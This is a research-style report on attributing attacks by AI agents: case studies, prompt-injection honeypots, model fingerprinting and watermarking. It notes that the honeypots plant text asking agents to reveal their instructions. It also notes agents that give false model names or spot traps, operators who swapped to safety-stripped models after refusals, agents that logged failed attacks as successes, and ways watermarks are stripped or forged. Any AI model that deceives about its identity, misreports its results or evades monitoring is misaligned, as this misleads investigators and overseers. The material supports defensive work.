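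In 2024 an affiliate of the ALPHV brand complained on a criminal forum that ALPHV had kept the whole $22 million ransom from Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments. Weeks later a newer brand, RansomHub, demanded money for the same data. When an affiliate changes brand, investigators can no longer link its attacks by name, and usually not by malware either. In this case the stolen data, the forum account and a bitcoin payment on a public ledger remained as evidence. Analysts can also compare how an affiliate breaks in before and after the change, but this will work less well if affiliates hand the break-in to a shared AI agent.

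Google tracks a group called TeamPCP that steals credentials by tampering with software packages, then sells the credentials or works with ransomware gangs, so whoever demands the money may have had no part in the original theft. The Hacker News reports that Google has followed TeamPCP from one credential-stealing program, SANDCLOCK, to its successor, DUSTMAKER, although the first is mostly in Python and the second in JavaScript. Investigators can therefore keep track of a group after it changes tools, at least if it operates for several months.

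### How far the investigations got

The main cases of the second half of 2026 stopped at very different points.

| Case | What investigators concluded about the operator | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|
| CyberStrikeAI, Japan | No evidence that the three attacks share an operator | Tool |
| ARTEX | Many unrelated users, including six groups that Microsoft tracks | Tool, and known groups for some attacks |
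| exploit_agent | Russian-speaking | Language |
| BOSSAI | One person in Hualien (Acronis); three suspects (Taiwanese authorities) | Individuals, not yet convicted |
| July attack on Taiwan's government | "Overseas hackers" (the ministry); suspected link to China (a security firm) | Possible sponsor |

CyberStrikeAI, like ARTEX, is an open-source framework for penetration testing. TrendAI, Trend Micro's business-security division, analysed three exposed servers that attackers had used against organisations in Japan (summarised in The Hacker News, *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets*, 2026). On the first server, CyberStrikeAI had divided the work among 44 agents during a short period in October. Its list included at least 19 identifiable organisations, at least 16 of them Japanese, and it had produced a report on each in the same format.

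TrendAI noted that these reports came from the platform rather than from an operator's own notes. They are good evidence of what the agents did but reveal little about the person who started them. TrendAI could say more about the attacker on the third server, who had used AI only to write tools and scripts. It described this operator as experienced, with established routines, and estimated that the same person had run at least six campaigns since January. Three servers are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference is what one would expect if a framework's routines replace its operator's.

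### BOSSAI and the undertaker

Acronis found a server that looked like a badly configured development machine but turned out to be the attacker's working platform. According to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026), the server held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, the operator's command history and victims' data. Acronis is highly confident that the attacker is one person in Hualien City, on Taiwan's east coast.

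The automation was incomplete, which helped attribution. The agents did not communicate with one another, so the operator pasted one agent's output into the next by hand. The commercial models refused to carry out attacks, so the operator used them to build the infrastructure and ran the attacks with "abliterated" models (open models with their safety training removed) on local machines. No provider could have logged those attacks, but the companies whose models refused may well have a record of the requests under an account.

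Even with all these files, Acronis could not tell whether the operator worked for anyone, and presumed the motive was money. Taiwanese investigators found out who was paying because they started with a customer. In September, police responding to a quarrel between an undertaker in Taoyuan and a bereaved family searched the undertaker, found a drug cartridge and arrested him. 詹 (2026), in *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊*, reports for Taiwan's public broadcaster that the undertaker had no registered company and falsely claimed that the authorities had sent him.

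Investigators then asked how the undertaker had learned of deaths so quickly. According to the police account in 蕃新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026), a joint team compared records of abnormal connections to the emergency systems with patterns of internet use and other digital evidence, and identified three men with IT skills. The Investigation Bureau says they ran BOSSAI from rented servers abroad. Officers searched homes in Hualien, Kaohsiung and Taoyuan in November, and a court ordered two of the three men detained and granted the third bail. In the Diamond Model's terms, the police found an adversary customer first and worked back to the operators.

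Acronis concluded that there was one attacker, but the authorities have three suspects. Both could be right if one man ran the agents while the others handled servers or sales. Acronis may also have mistaken several people sharing a platform for one, an easy error when agents enter most of the commands. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) points out that nothing published so far proves that the three took part in every BOSSAI attack across 11 countries. Police had already been investigating for two months when Acronis published its findings on 4 November. Acronis did not say in its report whether it had told the authorities, as The Hacker News notes, so it is unclear whether its work contributed to the arrests.

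### Russian comments and a suspected sponsor

Google's researchers also found exploit_agent, the system behind the fully automated attack they described in November, on an exposed server that held stolen data and tools for breaking into accounts. The data suggested the operator was particularly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had breached (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

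One of the Russian comments behind Google's attribution is in a configuration file. Otto reports that it tells the user to enter the keys for AI services there and not in a chat. AI coding assistants give this sort of advice to people building software with them. If an assistant wrote the comment, the Russian probably reflects the language the operator was typing in, which would make it a better clue than a comment in borrowed code. But a developer might equally have written it for someone else who was going to run the system, in which case the Russian speaker may not be the operator.

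Models also make this kind of clue easier to fake, since anyone can ask for comments in Russian. Even genuine Russian comments could come from any of more than 200 million speakers in many countries, so Google was right not to go further.

Otto also mentions that one of the operator's scripts deleted webshells (hidden pages through which an intruder controls a hacked server) that rival attackers had installed. An operator who does this wants sole use of the machine, as criminals who sell access often do, but spies have reason to remove rivals too.

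Investigators came closest to naming a sponsor after an attack on Taiwanese government agencies in July. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs blamed "overseas hackers" and confirmed that they had used AI agents, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). The technology site Tom's Hardware reported that an Israeli security firm suspected a link to China in what appears to be the same attack. The difference may have little to do with evidence, since only the ministry would be making a diplomatic accusation by naming China.

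### Noisy agents and their logs

The noise agents make is of limited use to defenders during an attack. The FBI notes that ARTEX's traffic may trigger alerts, but some intrusions reached privileged access in under three hours, which leaves little time to respond. Afterwards, the noise helps investigators reconstruct what the agent did, but not identify who sent it.

The logs and prompts on the operator's side are much more useful. An operator has to tell the agent what to do, and a prompt can reveal the operator's language, targets and level of knowledge. Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* analysed material left behind by attackers who used AI and found that their existing skill still made a large difference. Novices had limited success building malicious tools, while advanced users built sophisticated ones. Agents have made skill harder to judge from the attack alone, but investigators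 who recover the prompts may still be able to judge it.

These records need checking because agents record their mistakes as facts. BOSSAI's agents reported vulnerabilities that did not exist and recorded failed attempts as successes, according to Radar Digital. Acronis's findings are not entirely consistent either. The Hacker News points out that Acronis mentions stolen medical data in its summary, but says only that the records were exposed in its detailed account of the Taipei patient platform. An investigator who wants to prove a theft should compare the agent's log with the victim's.

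The larger problem is getting the operator's records. TrendAI, Acronis and Google all found servers that operators had left open to the internet. Operators who secure their servers or delete them in time rarely appear in published case studies, so these cases probably make short-lived operators look easier to investigate than they are.

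## Telling that an agent acted, and which model it ran on

Most victims never see the operator's server and have only their own logs. An investigator may be able to work out from these logs whether an agent carried out the attack and which language model it ran on. If the model came from a provider, the investigator then knows which company may hold the operator's account.

### Was it an agent?

An intruder may be typing commands by hand, running a script of fixed steps, or using an agent. A script is fast but cannot make sense of text that its author did not expect. A person can understand such text but needs several seconds to read and type. An agent can understand it and reply quickly, so a good test checks for both understanding and speed.

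Reworr and Volkov (2024) built a test of this kind in *LLM Agent Honeypot*. A honeypot is a decoy system that attracts attackers so that its owner can watch them. Theirs imitated badly secured servers that accept remote logins. They placed instructions for language models in the login message, the output of common commands and some files, a technique known as prompt injection. One instruction was to enter the meaningless command "cat8193". An attacker that did so might then receive a request to reveal its original instructions. The researchers also timed the replies, and in their own trials GPT-4o agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds.

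Timing alone would have flagged most of the scripts, which were just as fast, and the planted text alone might have flagged people who noticed it and played along. In one session the attacker followed the planted instructions but often paused for more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspect the attacker was human.

In about three months, the honeypots recorded 8,130,731 attempts, eight of which passed the planted-text test. In the team's slightly earlier count, published in *Hunting for AI Hackers*, seven had passed only that test and one had also passed the timing test. By December 2025 the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions, of which 14 passed the planted-text test and three passed both.

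Agents are so rare among the attacks that even a tiny error rate matters. If one ordinary session in a million followed the instructions for some other reason, the honeypots would have produced about 17 false alarms, more than the 14 cases they found. The three sessions that also replied quickly are much better evidence of an agent.

Newer models are harder to catch this way. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) ran 30 test attacks with five recent models against a server with planted text that asked for the model's name, and no agent gave its real one. Every agent called the text a prompt injection, and in 12 of the 21 attacks the researchers could assess, the agent then called the server a honeypot or trap. The agents sent something to the address in the text 27 times, so planted text can still expose an agent. But it also warns the agent, which may then tell its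 operator.

Errors are another clue. A simple script repeats a failed request unchanged, and people mistype commands, but an agent tends to read the error message and try something else. In one of the *Say Shibboleth* tests, a decoy server required every visitor to state which model it used. An agent running on Grok 4.6 sent 123 connection requests under 69 different names.

Amazon recently identified an AI agent by its speed and comprehension, without planting instructions for it to follow. Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, describes a decoy that offered fake tools while posing as a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, the standard way to connect models to outside tools and data. The visitor asked for a list of the tools and, within 348 milliseconds, picked out the one that returned cloud credentials. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7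 minutes without a syntax error.

The quick choice among unfamiliar tools is the best evidence of an AI agent, because nobody reads that fast, though a script that searched the descriptions for the word "credentials" could have made the same choice. The other signals are weaker. A skilled person could manage 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, or one every eight seconds, and a script makes no typing errors either. Antipov (2026), in *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации*, calls the intruder a "probable" AI in the headline, which seems about right. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, were similarly careful with some 30,000 website scans that may have come from agents, grading their evidence by confidence.

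Showing that an agent was present also means less than it did in 2024, because so many agents now have legitimate uses online. Thales, which sells protection against bots, found that 53 per cent of the traffic it observed was automated, and it now counts AI agents as a separate category (Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*). HUMAN Security, which also sells bot protection, reports that agent traffic grew by 7,851 per cent in a year, although crawlers collecting training data still account for 67.5 per cent of AI-driven traffic (MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*).

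Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, expect attackers' agents to blend in with the legitimate ones on a company's network and to have short-lived signatures. They want governments to fund honeypots to collect these signatures. However, *Say Shibboleth* cites an experiment in which an agent recognised common honeypots 97 per cent of the time when given suitable instructions, compared with 19 per cent without them.

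### Questioning a model

A model fingerprint is a set of features in a model's output or behaviour that reveals which model it is. Unlike a watermark, it is not deliberately added. Asking a model for its name is unreliable because models often get it wrong. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that several models claimed to be OpenAI's, probably because their developers had trained them on text from OpenAI models. Only one of the models tested gave its exact version.

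The tool LLMmap sends a model eight questions and compares the answers with those of known models. The useful questions include "Who created you?", requests that a model should refuse, ethical questions and sentences that mix languages. A small neural network learns which patterns of answers belong to which model. The researchers varied the system prompt, the instructions that tell a model how to behave in a particular application, and tested the tool only with prompts not used in training. It identified the right model among 42 about 95 per cent of the time with eight questions, and 90 per cent of the time with three.

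LLMmap is less accurate with models that were not in its training data. A second version compares a model's answers with a database of examples, so users can add a new model without retraining. It was right 91 per cent of the time for models it was trained on and 81 per cent for models that the researchers left out of training and then added to the database. When a model was missing from the database as well, the tool correctly reported no match about 82 per cent of the time.

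An investigator can use LLMmap only if the agent will answer questions. It might help with a fraud run through a chatbot, since the police can continue the conversation, but an agent breaking into a server has no reason to reply to its victim.

Some newer methods set the agent a task instead. *AgentTrace* (2026) makes an agent copy ambiguous strings into its tools and examines how it repairs the resulting failures. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses three pairs of small coding tasks to show whether the agent checks its edits, how it recovers from a temporary failure, and what it does when a program's specification contradicts its tests. The method distinguished 24 models with 91 to 99 per cent accuracy, depending on the agent framework (the "harness" in the title). Accuracy fell to about 80 per cent when the test included models without reference data.

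Wang and colleagues designed their method for customers who want to check that a provider is running the model it advertises. The customer chooses the tasks and controls the computer on which the agent works, but the victim of an attack does neither. Wang and colleagues also cite research showing that a provider can train a weaker model to imitate another's fingerprint, so fingerprints can also be used for a false flag.

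### Identifying a model from what it did

Investigators usually have to work from whatever the agent happened to do. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tested how much an agent's actions reveal. They had 14 models answer questions using Wikipedia and shop on Amazon, all through the same agent framework, while a program recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and the pauses between them. Timing was the most useful clue.

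The highest F1 score was 0.96, for the easiest model to identify on one set of tasks. The average over the four sets was 0.75, where guessing would give about 0.07. The score rose with the length of the session, from 0.27 after ten recorded events to 0.72 after 100. A defender who stops an agent early may therefore have too few events to identify the model, just as with techniques.

The fingerprint also depended heavily on the framework. A classifier trained to recognise models in one framework did little better than chance in another, though training on both brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. Prompting the agent to follow a fixed way of browsing cut the score on one shopping task from 0.92 to 0.44. Retraining on sessions with the new prompt restored the score, but an investigator with a single incident seldom knows what the operator's prompt said.

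The classifier also had trouble with unfamiliar models. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when the classifier had trained on it. When the researchers left it out of training, the classifier did worse than chance at recognizing it as unfamiliar on three of the four sets of tasks.

A break-in leaves commands to examine rather than clicks. *Say Shibboleth* describes an earlier system, Trace, that identified the right model family in 98 per cent of sessions from the commands an agent typed on a honeypot. But there were only seven candidate models, each from a different family, and all the agents faced the same scenario.

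Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues get more evidence by building decoys that require an agent to write something. Their servers appear to hold passwords and keys, but to collect them the agent must first complete the kind of paperwork a large company might require. It has to state which model it uses and then write, for example, a risk assessment or a note on how to undo a change. Fifteen models attacked these decoys, with tasks ranging from stealing data to staying unnoticed.

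The agents often gave a false name first, usually that of a retired model. Thirteen of the 15 models claimed at some point to be a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. The researchers therefore compiled a list of common false names and accepted the first plausible name that was not on it. This identified the model in 84 to 90 per cent of attacks. Writing style alone identified it in only 36 to 54 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. Using style when there was no usable name raised the total to between 90 and 92 per cent.

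An operator can tell an agent to give a false name. When the researchers did this with six models, identification by name fell from 95 to 8 per cent, while identification by style fell only from 81 to 77 per cent. The style figures are higher here because the test was easier. It involved only six models attacking in a single task, and the classifier already had examples of that task. The result shows that giving a false name barely changes a model's style, but it does not show that style identifies a model reliably.

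The researchers suggest trusting a name only if they have writing samples from that model, and otherwise identifying the model by its writing style. This raised accuracy against false names to 79 per cent. However, all the false names in the test belonged to models outside their collection, and the rule would not catch a false name that belonged to a model in it.

Other decoys identify the framework. For example, some frameworks hide parts of a password before the model sees it, and each has its own limit on how long it waits for a slow reply. The researchers used such differences to pick the right framework out of four in 92 per cent of attacks. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) does something similar for agents that browse the web, based on how they set up connections, request pages and interact with those pages. Knowing the framework could also help identify the model, because an investigator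 can then compare the attack with examples from the same framework.

### Fine-tuned copies

Anyone who has an open-weight model can train it further, or fine-tune it, and the new version may behave much like the original. LLMmap was least accurate on Llama 3 70B among its 42 models, at about 85 per cent, mainly because it confused the model with Smaug, a version fine-tuned by another company.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test for whether one model, the suspect, derives from another. The tester gives both models the same random prompts and counts how often their outputs match. Unrelated models also match sometimes, so the tester also counts how often the suspect matches each of a set of control models. If the suspect matches its supposed parent significantly more often than it matches the closest control, the tester concludes that the suspect derives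 from the parent. The test works because fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little.

Finding an unknown parent model among many candidates is harder. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which proposes a rival method, LLMmap ranked the right parent first in only 5 of 22 cases and among the top three in 11. But LLMmap's developers built it to recognise model versions, not to trace their ancestry.

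Both kinds of test need access to the suspect model, so they are mainly useful once investigators have seized or found the operator's server. At that point a private copy could be valuable evidence, just as a rare variant of ARTEX would be, but fingerprinting performs worst on the small differences between a copy and its original.

### When a 95 per cent test is usually wrong

Suppose a test catches 95 per cent of the sessions from model X and wrongly flags 5 per cent of all other sessions. If X produces 1 per cent of sessions, 100 in every 10,000 come from X, and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 95 of the 590 flagged sessions, or 16 per cent, come from X. That share would be much higher if X were common.

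| Share of traffic from X | Flagged correctly, per 10,000 sessions | Flagged wrongly | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

The test's likelihood ratio is 19 in every row (95 per cent divided by 5 per cent), so the rows differ only in the odds before the test.

LLMmap's 95 per cent accuracy is better than this example suggests, because the tool chooses among 42 models and its errors are split among the 41 wrong ones. If they were split evenly, only about 0.1 per cent of other models' traffic would be mistaken for X, and a flag would be right nearly 90 per cent of the time even if X produced 1 per cent of the traffic. In practice, the errors cluster among closely related models. A version that must always choose one of its 42 models will also misidentify every model it does not know.

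Writing style is much weaker evidence of which model an agent ran on. If a classifier identifies the correct model out of 15 half the time, and its errors are spread evenly over the other 14, then its identifications of a model with 1 per cent of the traffic are correct only about 12 per cent of the time.

Investigators can use other evidence to make a flag more reliable. Attackers mostly run ARTEX on DeepSeek models, so traces of the framework make DeepSeek a likely candidate before anyone examines a fingerprint. If 60 per cent of ARTEX attacks ran on X, a flag from the test in the example would be right 97 per cent of the time, though much of that confidence would come from recognising ARTEX.

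### What the model's name is worth

If a model is available only as a hosted service, identifying it narrows the search to the records of its developer and perhaps a few cloud companies that also sell access. Victims cannot always identify the model. Hugging Face, for example, could not name the one behind the 2026 intrusion into its systems.

If a model's weights are public, knowing that an agent used it hardly narrows the search for the operator, who may have rented the model from any of many hosting companies or run it themselves. Fingerprinting research has concentrated on these models, where identification helps investigators least, partly because researchers had little choice. *Say Shibboleth* includes few proprietary models because the most capable ones refused to carry out the attacks, and the researchers could test Claude Opus 5 only through a special access programme for security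 work.

An attack may also involve more than one model. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an intrusion into Mexican government bodies and water utilities, discovered in February 2026, in which the attacker used both OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. An investigator who identified only one of them could get its provider's records without realising that another company had the rest.

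## Watermarks in what agents write and do

Instead of relying on fingerprints, a provider can watermark its model's output with a statistical pattern that readers do not notice but that someone with the right key can test for. If an investigator has a phishing email or a script from a victim's server, the test could show whose model produced it, and some designs would also identify the customer's account.

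### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) set out the best-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The watermark changes this procedure slightly:

1. Software puts the previous token through a hash function, which always turns the same token into the same random-looking number.
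2. That number determines how the software splits the vocabulary into two lists. A fraction γ (gamma) of the tokens goes on a green list and the rest on a red list.
3. The software adds a constant, δ (delta), to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws the next token using the adjusted scores.

With a δ of 2, if two words are equally likely and only one is green, the model picks the green one 88 per cent of the time. If one word is almost certain, as "Obama" is after "Barack", the model writes it even if it is not green. The watermark therefore builds up only where more than one word is plausible.

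The test requires neither the model nor the prompt. The tester recreates the lists from the text itself and counts the green tokens. Someone who knows nothing about the lists will use green tokens about γ of the time, so the question is whether the text has too many. For g green tokens out of T:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The fraction divides the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce by the standard deviation, which measures how much that number normally varies.

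Suppose γ is 0.25 and 90 of an email's 200 tokens are green. Unmarked text of that length would average about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1, so z is about 6.5. Unmarked text would score that high about seven times in 10 billion.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the method on about 500 passages of 200 tokens, with half the vocabulary on the green list. They counted a passage as marked if z was above 4, which happens by chance in unmarked text about three times in 100,000. The test detected 98.4 per cent of the marked passages. Its likelihood ratio is around 30,000, compared with 19 for the 95 per cent fingerprint test in the previous section. If only 1 per cent of texts came from the marked model, a positive result would be right 99.7 per cent of the time.

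The passages in that experiment resembled news articles, which leave a model plenty of choice in wording. Most of the misses were passages that left it little choice, typically text it had memorised.

### Why one command is too short

An agent that breaks into a computer mostly writes commands. Suppose one command has 20 tokens, nine of them green. That is the same 45 per cent as in the email, but z is only about 2.1, and chance alone would produce nine or more green tokens about 4 per cent of the time. A defender who applied this threshold to a million ordinary commands would flag about 40,000 of them.

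The 4 per cent comes from an exact calculation. The usual bell curve gives about 2 per cent because it is a poor approximation for short texts. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses an exact binomial test for this reason, though it draws the lists slightly differently.

An investigator can get stronger evidence by combining commands. Four such commands would have 36 green tokens out of 80, which happens by chance about once in 12,000 tries. But the commands must all come from the same model and differ from one another. The same pair of words always gets the same colour, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting a repeated phrase only once.

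Even 45 per cent is optimistic for commands, because the operating system determines most of what the agent types. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a line of code that sums a list of numbers, which a person and a model would write in much the same way. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) proposes a scheme for output that leaves the model few choices. It spreads codewords over blocks of text so that a detector can tolerate errors and deletions. This might help with a long script, but a single short command leaves too few choices for any scheme to work.

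### The mark in Claude's text

Watermarks for text are now in commercial use. Google DeepMind published its method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024. The model draws several candidates for the next token from its ordinary probabilities, and these go through a tournament. A secret key and the few preceding tokens determine each candidate's score, and the higher score usually wins each round. Over a long text, the chosen tokens score higher than chance would produce, and someone with the key can measure the difference. The key favours different words in different contexts, so the model does not use any word more often overall.

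Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of this method. Google DeepMind had tried it on part of the traffic to its Gemini model and found no significant difference in users' ratings. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the marks cover text from supported models wherever customers use them, including the API (the interface other software calls), the coding agent Claude Code and other companies' clouds. Text that agents write with these models therefore carries the mark too.

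Anthropic warns that watermarks are hard to detect in short passages and generally weaker in code than in prose. SynthID-Text leaves text unmarked when the same few preceding tokens have appeared before, so an agent that repeatedly types similar commands leaves less evidence than a log of that length would normally contain.

A positive result means that Claude probably processed the text, but Claude may not have composed it. A criminal gang could write its own ransom note and ask Claude to translate it, and the translation would carry the mark. The mark contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation, so investigators would know which company to approach but not whose account to ask about, as with a successful fingerprint test.

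They also need the company's help to run the test. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to organisations such as regulators, police forces and independent researchers. Without the key, an outsider may struggle to establish even that a model is marked. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried this with a published method that looks for a watermark's effects on a model's choices. The method found the watermark Desyatirikov had put on a small model, but in ten set-ups it never found one on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked.

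A redesigned test found a shift in Fable's choices but none in two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. The result was formally inconclusive, partly because Fable refused 44 per cent of the requests. After Anthropic watermarked the other two models, one of them showed a shift of the same size, which makes a watermark the most likely explanation. Even so, an investigator could hardly use such a result as evidence in court.

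### Marks that name an account

A provider could give each account its own watermark key. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes how the provider can then test a text with every key and name the account whose key gives the strongest result.

If a provider tested a text that no model wrote against a million accounts, with a false-match rate of three in 100,000 per test, about 30 accounts would match by chance. The provider can correct for this by dividing the overall error rate it will tolerate by the number of accounts. To keep the overall risk at three in 100,000, each test must have an error rate of three in 100 billion.

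This requires a longer text, but the length needed depends much less on the number of accounts than on how freely the model could choose its words. The figures below are for the green-list test with γ = 0.25.

| Share of tokens that are green | Tokens needed to test one key | Tokens needed to test a million accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | about 90 | about 230 |
| 30% | about 1,300 | about 3,400 |

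When 45 per cent of the tokens are green, each tenfold increase in the number of accounts adds only about 25 tokens to the length of text needed to identify one of them. A long phishing email could therefore be enough to identify one account among millions. If the model had few choices of wording and only 30 per cent of the tokens were green, the investigator would need several pages of output.

Other schemes use one key and write an identifier into the text, bit by bit. Twenty bits are enough for a million accounts. *Advancing Beyond Identification* (2023) is an early version, intended for tracing malicious users. A scheme that uses the same signal both to detect AI text and to identify the user wrongly flags unmarked text more often as the number of users it can distinguish grows. Fu and Russell (2025) explain this problem in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*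 and propose embedding a separate mark for each purpose. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) gives a way to trace text to members of a group who combine their outputs to confuse the test.

Account marks would also let a provider trace published text to whoever requested it, including a whistleblower or a dissident. *QuantileMark* (2026) argues that the risk is limited because only the provider can link the identifier to a person, and the mark matters only once someone else has the text. This argument assumes that users can trust the provider and any government that can compel it to identify them.

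For attribution, an account mark is only as good as the account, and some operators use stolen or resold access.

### Code

Marking code is harder than marking prose, because a program that uses the wrong word may not run. *Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (2025) compared several approaches. Adding a green-list mark to code cut the share of programs that passed their tests by about 49 per cent on average. The detector scored a marked program above an unmarked one only 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Methods that rename variables and rearrange the code's structure reduced the pass rate by less than 5 per cent. The comparison comes from the developers of one of those methods, but customers are unlikely to accept a mark that breaks about half their working programs.

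*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) had a model rewrite finished code to add a watermark. It also found a trade-off between keeping the programs working and making the watermark detectable.

Some methods avoid breaking the program by marking only the places where the model has a real choice. *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) found that a simple edit that didn't change what the program did greatly weakened two of these methods. It proposes marking fewer places and choosing ones where the mark is more likely to survive. *RoCoMark* (2026) is meant to withstand a language model rewriting the whole program. Resistance to editing matters because an intruder who has an agent write malware can easily have another model revise it.

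### Choices of action

A watermark can also go into an agent's choices about what to do. *Agent Guide* (2025), an early scheme, makes an agent slightly more likely to pick certain behaviours from a list. *AgentMark* (2026) hides an identifier in how the agent selects its next plan but leaves the probability of each plan unchanged, so the mark should not make the agent worse at its job. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) puts the signal in the order of actions, so that it can survive damage to the log.

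Rahaman, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a scheme called AgentAnchor in *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents*. At each step, the agent lists its possible actions with their probabilities. The software uses a secret key, a session identifier and the agent's recent observations to divide the actions into two groups, then favours one group or the other depending on the owner's identification number. A verifier with the key can later recover the number from the log. The tests used a small open-weight model, Gemma 2 9B, on simulated household tasks and in a simulated online shop.

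| Test | Household tasks | Online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed owner confirmed from one log | 47 of 50 | 17 of 30 |
| Owner picked out of 256 from one log | 42 of 50 | 13 of 30 |
| Owner picked out of 256 from five logs together | 10 of 10 | 6 of 6 |

In these tests, the verifier never named the wrong owner or found a mark in an unmarked log, but damage to the logs made it much less likely to confirm the right owner. When the researchers deleted 30 per cent of the steps from the household logs, it confirmed the owner from a single log in only 13 of 50 cases, though it still identified the owner from eight of the ten groups of five logs. Changing certain fields in the log erased the mark completely.

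The watermark's effect on the agent's performance is unclear. AgentAnchor limits how far it can shift the probabilities at each step, but small shifts can add up over a long task. Rahaman and colleagues do not claim that a marked agent succeeds as often as an unmarked one.

These schemes suit disputes between parties who both keep records, such as an online marketplace and the company whose shopping agent made a purchase. They are of little use after a break-in, because the agent's owner has to switch the watermark on and a malicious operator has no reason to. AgentAnchor also needs a log of the actions the agent could have taken and how likely each was, but the victim's log contains only what the agent did.

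### Removing and forging marks

Light editing does not remove a good text watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens of a 1,000-token text in the most damaging way. With half the vocabulary green, z would still be about 6.3. The attacker would have to change about a quarter of a long text to remove the mark.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that no watermark can survive every attack that preserves the quality of the output, provided the attacker can judge whether a changed version is still good and can make small random changes that often leave it good. By repeating such changes, the attacker gradually rewrites the output until no trace of the watermark is left, without needing the key or any knowledge of the method.

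Defenders of watermarking can reply that the proof concerns determined attackers. Removing a watermark takes extra work, and many criminals do not even hide their own servers. The proof's assumptions are also easier to meet for some outputs than others. An attacker can check a program by running it, but random changes to a program usually break it. An investigator can infer very little from a missing watermark, because careful operators are the most likely to have removed it.

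A forged mark could do more harm, because it would point investigators towards an innocent party. Rahaman and colleagues cite an attack on text watermarks in which the attacker queried a marked model, approximated its watermarking rules and produced text with a false mark. The attack cost less than $50 and succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on average.

Rahaman and colleagues then tried the same kind of forgery on agents' actions. A simulated attacker studied 200 marked logs of household tasks and altered 50 unmarked ones to match. When the scheme's key depended only on circumstances that recur across sessions, between 9 and 41 of the 50 forgeries passed as the claimed owner's, depending on the design. With a new identifier for every session, one passed, and the verifier attributed none to the owner when it had to choose among all 256. But when the attacker had already seen the sessions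 in question, 44 passed. Someone trustworthy therefore has to issue the session identifiers and make sure nobody reuses them.

If text carried account marks, an attacker could frame a customer without forging a mark, by copying a passage the customer had published into a fraudulent email. The best protection is for the provider to compare the marked text with its own records, which should show when the customer generated the passage and what for.

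Watermarking is least useful for open-weight models. SynthID-Text and the green list use software outside the model's parameters to mark text as the model chooses each token, so an operator who downloads the model can run it without that software. Developers can instead train the model itself to produce the watermark, but further training can gradually remove it. The attackers who ran ARTEX on DeepSeek models may therefore have left no watermark.

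### What European law requires

Companies have introduced text watermarks largely because of the European Union's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported the December deadline when it arrived.

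A voluntary code of practice, which has around 190 signatories by Anthropic's count, sets out how a provider can comply. According to the law firm Freshfields, the code requires watermarks in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, while fingerprinting and internal logging are optional. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that one of the code's chairs said watermarks reduce quality only in very short texts. Another law firm, PLMJ, notes that the code restricts watermark detection in free-form text to specialists because detection is less reliable there.

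The duty covers little of what an intruding agent does. In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2026) explained how it interprets Article 50:

| What the agent produces | Must the provider mark it? |
|---|---|
| An email, post or report of more than 200 tokens for people to read | Yes |
| A shorter message | Not under the code |
| Source code, scripts and configuration files, including their comments | No |
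| Web requests and browser actions | No |
| Messages that only other machines will read | No |

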